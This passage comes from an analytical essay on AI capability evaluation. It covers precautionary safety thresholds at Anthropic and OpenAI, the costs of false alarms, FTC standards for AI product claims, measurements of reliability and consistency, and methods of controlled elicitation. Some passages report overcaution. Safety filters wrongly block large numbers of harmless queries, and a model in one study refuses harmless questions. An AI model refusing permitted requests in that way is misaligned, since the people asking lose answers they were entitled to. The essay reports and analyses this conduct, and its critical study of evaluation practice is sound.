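But the evaluator had to make many decisions before reaching the 40, and here Douglas's argument is stronger. In Semgrep's single-function test, for example, stricter grading turned all of GPT-5.4's successes into failures. Suppose that in another test 30 of 100 runs are clear successes and 15 are borderline. The evaluator should publish both 30% and 45%. But ten such choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result, so the evaluator has to settle most of the choices. The evaluator should probably settle each one by what seems most likely to be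 true, because choosing the cautious option every time would make the result more cautious than readers could tell.

It is harder to deal with the amount of elicitation by reporting a probability. There are always more prompts and scaffolds to try, so somebody has to decide when to stop, and it makes sense to continue for longer if a missed capability could lead to deaths. A probability can describe the doubt that remains when the search stops, but it doesn't determine how much doubt is acceptable. Evaluators who follow Jeffrey and report probabilities therefore still need to consider how bad different errors would be when they plan their work.

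### Precautionary safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a stricter set of measures against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed these measures. Its policy at the time applied the standard both to models that had reached a capability threshold and to models it couldn't yet place sufficiently far below one. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove the measures if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

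Anthropic had started work on the measures before it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them, but the company expected that models in the near future might. This made it easier to act early on Opus 4, since much of the work was already done.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, was confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that a company treats as if it had. Saying that a model has reached ASL-3 is an estimate of what it can do, while treating it as if it had is a decision, which a company could reasonably make even if it thinks the model probably hasn't reached ASL-3.

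OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In what it called a precautionary approach, OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It then made the same decision, in nearly the same words, for gpt-5-thinking, and later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry.

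Readers can easily miss this qualification. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's cautious decision as a finding about the model when it wrote that ChatGPT agent's High designation "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Anyone who counts High designations to track how fast AI is improving would make the same mistake, because the count also rises when a company becomes more cautious.

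Outsiders also can't learn much from "no definitive evidence" about how cautious OpenAI was being. The phrase would fit either a 5% or an 80% chance that the model had the capability. A reader who thinks a missed capability is nine times as bad as a false alarm would act at 80% but not at 5%.

### Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected to happen. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such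 help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example uses effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If effective scale grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

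This definition uses more than one standard of proof. "Plausible" sets a low standard, so Anthropic needs only modest evidence that AI is the cause. "Expect" normally sets a higher one, since people who expect something usually think it more likely than not.

In a risk report published in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, though SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quoted it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR had access to. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been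 more informative to the public than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 35% can hold both opinions, and should already have acted if acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early. With the same ratio, and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the uncertainty about the speed-up, a developer should act when its best estimate of the speed-up reaches about 1.5.

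METR published its main findings on November 5. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks.

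Anthropic had written in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) On November 9, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

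These statements contradict one another less than they seem to. Most researchers' doubts were about July, while Cotra was writing about the autumn. As Zinner points out, the statement about Mythos 5.2 is about one model, and the prospectus is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

Zinner also gives a good reason for acting on a forecast: benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. A company that waits for the trend to become clear will make its safety decision after the work it was supposed to govern. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several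 plausible interpretations. According to Zinner, the redactions covered forecasts for future models. Readers therefore have Anthropic's verdict without the probabilities that Jeffrey would have asked for, and can't work out whether they would have reached the same verdict given their own view of the error costs.

The verdict has some practical consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It must also obtain a full outside review whenever a risk report covers models past the threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions. Most of this would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm and Anthropic could sensibly act on a modest probability. The policy's recommendations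 for the whole industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Acting on them by mistake would hurt a company far more, so the company would need to be more confident first.

### What false alarms cost

Those who argue for caution tend to describe the harm from a missed capability in detail but say little about the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 measures might occasionally affect legitimate queries. Even a low error rate can block many legitimate queries when nearly all queries are harmless. For example, if people send a model 10 million queries and 100 of them seek help with a weapon, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful queries and about 100,000 harmless ones. The filter is still worth using if stopping a harmful query prevents more than about 1,000 times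 the harm caused by blocking a harmless one, which is easy to believe for biological weapons and much harder to believe for minor fraud.

Some false alarms cause the kind of harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. A filter that blocks questions about software flaws also blocks people who want to fix them, and one that blocks questions about viruses can delay work on vaccines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, but left open whether the company's approach would prevent misuse while supporting beneficial uses.

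The harm a false alarm would cause affects when a developer should act. If missing a capability is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 10%. If blocked security work triples the harm of a false alarm, that threshold rises to 25%.

Developers can also reduce the harm from false alarms, which justifies acting earlier. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 filters at extended help with weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It also gives some users access to models without the filters. Because Anthropic runs the model on its own computers, it can loosen a safeguard that proves unnecessary. Developers can't make corrections after publishing a model's weights, which is a reason for more caution beforehand.

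## Product claims and the ordinary user

Capability estimates that err on the high side out of caution help a developer plan safeguards, but they would mislead a customer choosing an AI product. Advertisements rarely state the conditions behind a claim, so buyers assume it applies to their own situation. Someone who reads that an assistant "can prepare your tax return" will expect it to prepare a return like theirs nearly every time they ask. They are assuming default use, which means using a product as sold, with its standard settings and without special skill.

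### What advertisers have to show

American consumer law treats claims in much the same way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) defines a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choice. The agency considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, and warns that accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company therefore can't defend the claim "our assistant can do this" by pointing to an unusual setup in which it is true.

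The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, a company could assume that its customers will build a scaffold if it sells model access to software engineers, but not if it sells a phone app to the public.

Advertisers also need evidence before they make a claim. Under its substantiation policy, the FTC (1984) expects a company that writes "tests prove" to have at least the level of support it advertises. For other factual claims, the amount of evidence needed depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one and the cost of gathering evidence. A claim about drafting contracts needs better evidence than one about drafting party invitations because a false claim about contracts could do more harm. Safety decisions also depend on the consequences of being wrong.

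The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) contains the most detailed rules on typical results. The rules concern customers' testimonials, so they apply to test scores only by analogy. In one example, three homeowners say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, but fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. Adding "Results not typical" doesn't help, because when the FTC tested such disclaimers, consumers still took the results as representative. The seller should instead disclose what buyers can generally expect, such as an average saving of $35 a month, and have evidence for that figure.

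British advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. *ASA Ruling on Misleading Clinically Proven Claim* (2026), from the cosmetics trade association CTPA, describes an April ruling by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) against a claim that a skin serum was "clinically proven" to work in two weeks. The company had relied on a ten-week study. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it advertises quick answers using a test score that the model needed an hour per question to achieve. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers misleading statements about the results and "material features" of tests. Those features could plausibly include a model's tools and computing budget.

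### DoNotPay and Workado

DoNotPay sold a subscription service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists what the company said the service could do, including drafting "ironclad" demand letters and challenging speeding tickets. According to the complaint, DoNotPay never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer and hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

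The final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). Under the order, DoNotPay also needs adequate evidence before it can claim in its advertising that the service is as good as a human lawyer. A member of the public had asked the FTC to also require disclaimers about possible errors. The FTC declined, relying instead on the requirement that DoNotPay have evidence before it makes claims about legal services.

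According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate across all types of text from AI programs. The complaint alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. In testing, the tool was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-written text. Even 98% accuracy on student essays would have been very weak evidence of how well the tool worked on marketing copy.

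The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The complaints allege different gaps in the evidence: DoNotPay had not tested its product against the standard it advertised, a human lawyer's work, and Workado's figure didn't hold for the kind of text its customers had. It is less clear what evidence would have been enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note on the Workado case, describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing.

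### Enforcement in 2026

In May 2026 the FTC announced a case against CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms over an "Active Listening" tool. The firms allegedly told small businesses that AI would pick out relevant conversations from smart devices and use them to target advertisements. The FTC alleges that they used no such tool and resold email lists at a large markup. The proposed settlement totals $930,000. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the case is the agency's thirteenth since 2024 over exaggerated AI marketing, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses.

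Air AI, which the FTC accused of misleading entrepreneurs about earnings and refunds, also settled. CFO Dive reports an $18 million judgment, most of it suspended because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They will pay $50,000.

Lawyers disagree about what this record means. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* argues that the agency has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do. Its main evidence is that the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. But the Rytr case was about what customers might do with the service, and the agency later concluded that the complaint didn't support a violation (Holland & Knight, 2026). The reversal is therefore weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a false accuracy figure. The CMG and Air AI cases don't settle that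 either, since CMG concerned a tool that allegedly didn't exist and Air AI concerned promises about money. Of these cases, Workado is still the closest precedent for a real product whose score depends on test conditions.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI accuracy aimed mainly at companies that secretly steer a model's answers. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft generally treats errors caused by technical limits as less of a concern. It also suggests that a disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect. An occasional wrong answer is therefore unlikely to count as deception by itself, but a company could still deceive customers about how often wrong answers occur.

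### Why an average overstates what users can rely on

An accurate average can still give buyers too much confidence. Suppose an assistant handles 97% of requests correctly, and its failures are random and independent. Someone who makes 20 requests a day will get through only about 54% of days without an error. If a job has ten steps and each must be right, the assistant will complete it about 74% of the time. The user also doesn't know which answers are wrong, so they may have to check all of them to find the 3%.

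*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and ran each question six times on 18 models, without tools and at the highest reasoning effort tested for each model. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

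The stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions four times. If a model answered a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Multiplying this figure for the four questions gives the score for the group. A model that is right every time scores 100%, but a single mistake in the 24 runs cuts the score to 33%. On this measure, the top five models averaged 86%. (The more familiar pass@k goes the other way, because it rewards a model for succeeding at least once.)

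If failures were spread evenly and at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Trying again may help with the second kind, if the user can recognise a right answer, but it won't help with the first.

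Models with similar average accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter consistency measure. Part of the gap came from Opus refusing harmless questions, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Counting refusals this way is right for a product claim, because a customer whose request is refused gets no answer.

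Reasoning effort matters as well. The table compares the highest setting tested with the low one.

| Model | One try, highest (%) | One try, low (%) | All 16 right, highest (%) | All 16 right, low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 94.9 | 92.4 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 96.9 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 79.3 | 67.6 | 35.3 |

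At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score drops by only about 3 points, but its consistency drops by 18. Gemini 4 Neon does about equally well at both settings.

None of these figures predicts how often a model will fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they used while writing the test had answered incorrectly, so the test is harder than a random sample of simple requests. Few users need 16 correct answers in a row, and a product with tools might do better. People working without calculators or other aids answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the study didn't test their consistency across repeated tries.

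The same problem affects agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from GAIA and from a simulated customer service desk. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The agents performed fairly well when tools failed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. That matters for ordinary users, who don't know which wording the company tested.

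Part of the reliability score measures whether an agent gets the same outcome each time. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. It is also 1 for an agent that always fails, so buyers need to see consistency alongside accuracy.

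Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works unattended. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but an AI customer service agent may issue the wrong refund before anyone checks. The claim that a product "can handle refunds" therefore needs stronger evidence if the product sends the money itself.

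Their results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold, and the newest models they tested are no longer the leading ones. Reliability may now be improving faster, at least on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the share of groups with all 16 answers right rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2.

### When a footnote is enough

Suppose a company advertises a $20 monthly plan with the line "Answers 90% of expert science questions correctly". The model got that score at maximum reasoning effort, with web search and a code interpreter. The $20 plan includes none of these, and without them the model answers 60% correctly. The score is real, but most people who read the advertisement will think it describes the plan.

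In an advertisement described in the FTC's guides, a man says that he lost 110 pounds in six months by drinking diet shakes, eating only raw vegetables and exercising for six hours a day. The advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about how much weight they would lose, because he clearly describes his exceptional circumstances. Saying only that he used the shakes "together with diet and exercise" wouldn't be enough.

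The AI company has a harder job than the shake company. Everyone understands six hours at the gym, but many buyers won't know what "maximum reasoning effort" means. Anyone determined enough can also follow the dieter's regime, while subscribers to the $20 plan can't turn on a setting the plan doesn't have. The company therefore has to explain in the footnote that the plan lacks this setting and what difference that makes.

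Applying the FTC's principles to four possible notes gives roughly the following results.

| Note accompanying the 90% claim | What the buyer learns | Does it cure the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Results may vary" | Nothing about the plan | No |
| "Tested at maximum reasoning effort with tools" | How the company ran the test | No, because the plan seems to include both |
| "Tested with features not included in this plan" | That the score doesn't apply to the plan | Doubtful, because buyers may still expect something close to 90% |
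| "60% on this plan, 90% on Pro with tools and maximum reasoning" | What each plan achieves | Probably, if it is as prominent as the headline |

Even the last note fails if it appears only after a click or in type too small to read on a phone. The note also requires the company to test the $20 plan. The company could check whether the note works by showing the advertisement to likely buyers and asking what score they would expect from the plan. The FTC's guides allow for such evidence, although the agency doubts that disclaimers like "Results not typical" would pass.

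A missing footnote would matter much less if the plan scored 89%, because hardly anyone would choose differently. The company can't assume this, because in the reliability results above, lower reasoning effort made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon but a large difference to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the advertisement promises answers users can depend on, the company should compare consistency as well as average scores.

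### Who counts as a typical user

A success rate averaged over all users may not match the rate that any one of them gets. A more informative claim would give both a success rate and the share of users who reach it, for example "at least 95% correct for four users in five".

The FTC's weight-loss examples suggest several ways a claim about "typical" results can mislead. If a few extreme results pull up the mean, the seller should use the median. Suppose nine in ten customers of an AI product save one hour a week and the tenth saves 20. The mean is 2.9 hours, but the typical customer saves one. A range such as "between 1 and 20 hours" would be true, but buyers couldn't tell from it that most customers save only one.

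Ordinary users also include people who give up. In another example, customers who stay on a diet programme for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who start it stay that long. Advertising the 35-pound loss misleads new customers, even if the advert mentions the six months. An AI company would make the same mistake if it surveyed only people who were still subscribed after a year, since those with poor results would probably have left.

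A company can easily account for differences between plans by giving a figure for each, because buyers know which plan they are considering. Differences in skill are harder to handle, since people may misjudge their own. The company would do better to group users by something they can check, such as whether they are in their first month or have completed a training course. It should then test real requests from each group at the plan's default settings.

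Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study by Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability, including the burden of checking answers, was the most common concern about AI. That finding supports reporting reliability, but it doesn't show how success rates differ between beginners and experts. Companies are well placed to find out, because their records can show how many customers ever change the default settings.

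### The case for advertising the best result

Companies have some good reasons to publish their best scores. A customer who is willing to learn wants to know what good practice can achieve, and an average that includes careless users could hide it. Products also improve quickly, so a six-month study of typical users might describe a model that the company has already replaced. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, for instance, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

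The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration in advertising, and the ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* gives the example of car insurance that "really solves your problems". The FTC is also slower to bring cases over products that are cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, since a seller who disappoints customers will lose repeat business. A monthly subscription might seem to meet these criteria.

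But reliability is hard to judge from a short trial. If a product fails 3% of the time, a customer who tries it on ten tasks has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. Many DoNotPay customers would have struggled to judge a legal document even after reading it closely. The need for repeat business puts little pressure on a seller when customers can't tell that something has gone wrong.

Rapid improvement is a reason to test often and date each result. It doesn't justify claiming abilities that only a later version may have, because advertisers need evidence before they make a claim. A company can still publish its best score for customers who want to learn, as long as it explains what reaching that score requires and gives equal prominence to what the plan on sale usually does.

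## Scientific claims, controlled elicitation and fair comparison

A buyer wants to know how well a product will usually work, while a scientist often wants to know why a model performed as it did. Answering the scientist's question takes a result that isolates one cause and that others can repeat. To test a new training method, for example, researchers compare models that differ only in that method and record all the conditions. These conditions don't have to resemble everyday use.

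*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment on OpenAI's consumer health tool. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 variants of each, changing the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. The medical facts stayed the same, so the researchers could trace changes in the tool's advice to these other details. In borderline cases, remarks that played down the symptoms raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%.

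That is good evidence about what influences the tool. The study drew more attention for finding that the tool's advice wasn't urgent enough in about half of its responses to emergencies. It is much harder to tell whether that result reflects a weakness in the tool or the conditions of the test.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends their solution of separating competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does when tested). For example, people who know English well still stumble over sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory.

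Babies know that unsupported objects fall, even though the way they handle toys doesn't show it. They drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands, so this is weak evidence of what they know. When psychologists instead showed infants puppet shows in which some objects floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

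Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. That failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because the vocal tract, the most obvious alternative explanation, can't account for it.

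Firestone draws three rules for comparing people with machines from earlier research on image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a machine mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the machine, the changes needed to fool it also made the cat look doglike to people.
- Give people the machine's limits. A machine that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" may have had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
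- Fit the task to each. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rodents and money to adults, because a rat has no use for dollars.

The last rule is in tension with the other two because it makes the conditions different, while they make the conditions more alike. The same tension appears in arguments about how to compare AI models.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

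Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build the distinction between competence and performance into a definition. They start from the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. They object that the model might succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but it has only repeated a number. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also answer 57 by luck. A more common case is a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers during training.

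Their definition adds a condition to exclude such cases:

Model M can do task T if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at T on the test questions where the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing T.

As a rough formula, with r again for the rate that counts as reliable, this is

M can do T ⇔ there is a B such that P(success | output directed at T, B) ≥ r.

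Harding and Sharadin call an output that is directed at the task "trying", but they don't claim that models have intentions. They propose a two-part test of behaviour. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is trying to add should therefore give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to say 57 fails the first part because it also says 57 for 24 + 34. The model that picks a random number fails the second because it may pick a different one when the wording changes.

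A wrong answer can still be an attempt at the task. If a model's sums are always one too low, however the user phrases the question, the best explanation is that it is attempting addition but doing it badly.

The definition leads to a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
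3. Put every question to the model and record its output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs are attempts at the task, and discard the others.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on its attempts under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do the task. If there is no such set, conclude that it can't.

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 arithmetic questions, attempts the other 80 and gets 76 right. Its ordinary accuracy is 76%, but its success rate on attempts is 95%. A researcher studying the model's arithmetic ability should use the 95%, and a customer should use the 76%. If the model had attempted only five questions and got them all right, the researcher would have little evidence of its ability, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases.

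### Problems with "trying"

On this definition, ordinary refusal training can mask a capability, because it makes a model less likely to try but doesn't much change how well it would do if it tried. Harding and Sharadin recognise that perfect refusal training is a problem for the definition. If no prompt could ever get the model to try, most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They aren't sure that this last claim is even definitely true or false, given how thin their notion of trying is.

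They offer a repair based on Mandelkern and colleagues' account of ability, which requires a suitable action to be practically available. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability of producing text that counts as the action. After perfect refusal training, that probability is practically zero, so the model no longer has the ability. The repair seems right for this extreme case, but it makes availability a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how probable an output must be to count as available. That threshold would be much lower for an attacker who can make a million attempts than for an office worker.

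The behavioural test can't distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as real understanding of language and a perfect imitation of it. In translation, almost any change to the text matters to the task, so the second part of the test is hard to apply. It is also unclear how far a question must differ from one in the training data before a correct answer stops looking memorised. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model.

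The test can also discard genuine mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 long multiplications right, and its errors are random slips. If the researchers reword every question once, about 36 of the 60 right answers will be right again. Nearly all the other answers will change, so the test will classify them as non-attempts. The remaining 36 are all correct, so a model with 60% accuracy gets a perfect score. Researchers who use the protocol should therefore publish the share of outputs they discarded, which here is about 64%.

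### Should every model get the same prompt?

In 2022, Liang and colleagues published HELM, a framework that tested every language model with the same prompts. According to Harding and Sharadin, HELM's developers accepted that other prompts would produce better scores and might change the ranking. But they regarded prompts as part of the user's behaviour, and hoped that future models would all work well with the same prompts.

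Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do. A shared prompt may hold one model back more than another, much as a spoken test would hold back a chimpanzee. They would instead look for the conditions under which each model does best. Their approach would still rule out a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that copies the answer isn't trying to do the task.

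The two rules can rank the same models differently, as these invented results show.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both | 70% | 62% | A |
| Best setup for each | 77% | 81% | B |
| Best setup for each, up to $1 per task | 74% | 69% | A |

HELM's rule suits a buyer like the bank that has to use one fixed prompt, while Harding and Sharadin's rule suits a claim about competence. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improves arithmetic may need both. Even with the prompt held fixed to isolate the effect of training, the new model might lead only because training taught it to cope with that prompt's format. In that case, the lead would disappear once each model had a prompt that suited it.

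The last row shows a third rule, equal cost. Model B's best setup costs $3 per task and Model A's costs $1.50, so a $1 limit rules out both setups. With a $3 limit, B leads again. Anyone who compares models at equal cost therefore has to state the limit, and preferably show results at several cost limits.

Comparing models with equal computing budgets is most useful when extra computing could explain a result. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with closely matched models that don't. On an established mathematics benchmark, both kinds had similar pass@k scores with the same token budget, so any lead the reasoning models have without that limit may come from the extra tokens. On newer competition problems, the reasoning models stayed ahead. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because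 the problems needed more reasoning or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data, so they turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control. With equal budgets, the ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models led on medium ones, and both failed on hard ones.

Researchers can also equalise effort, for example by trying 20 prompts on each model. This addresses a practical weakness in Harding and Sharadin's rule, that nobody knows when they have found the best conditions. A company that spends a month tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's hasn't compared the two models at their best. Equal hours don't guarantee equal effort, though, because an evaluator who knows one family of models well will make faster progress with it.

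### Tuning without fooling oneself

Because the best of many prompts owes part of its score to luck, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the answers
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
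- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score only.

Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. The network calls tuning on the same items as the final test "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of items matters more. If 25 of a benchmark's 100 items are kept for the final score, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which is far too wide to establish Model B's four-point lead. With 250 items kept for the final score, the margin is about 5 points, which is still too wide. On a very large benchmark, evaluators can tune on much less than 70% of the items and keep more for the final score.

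The margin of error also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Running the same questions many times can give a very precise estimate of the first, but the second stays less certain because a different selection of questions might have given a different result. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. A claim that a training method improves arithmetic in general needs evidence about accuracy on the wider range.

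Preregistration and good records can address choices that a separate evaluation set can't. For preregistration, the network wants researchers to approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model. Researchers can't name the best prompt in advance, but they can commit to how many prompts they will try, how they will score the results, how they will identify attempts and when they will stop. Otherwise they might keep tuning until they get a result they like.

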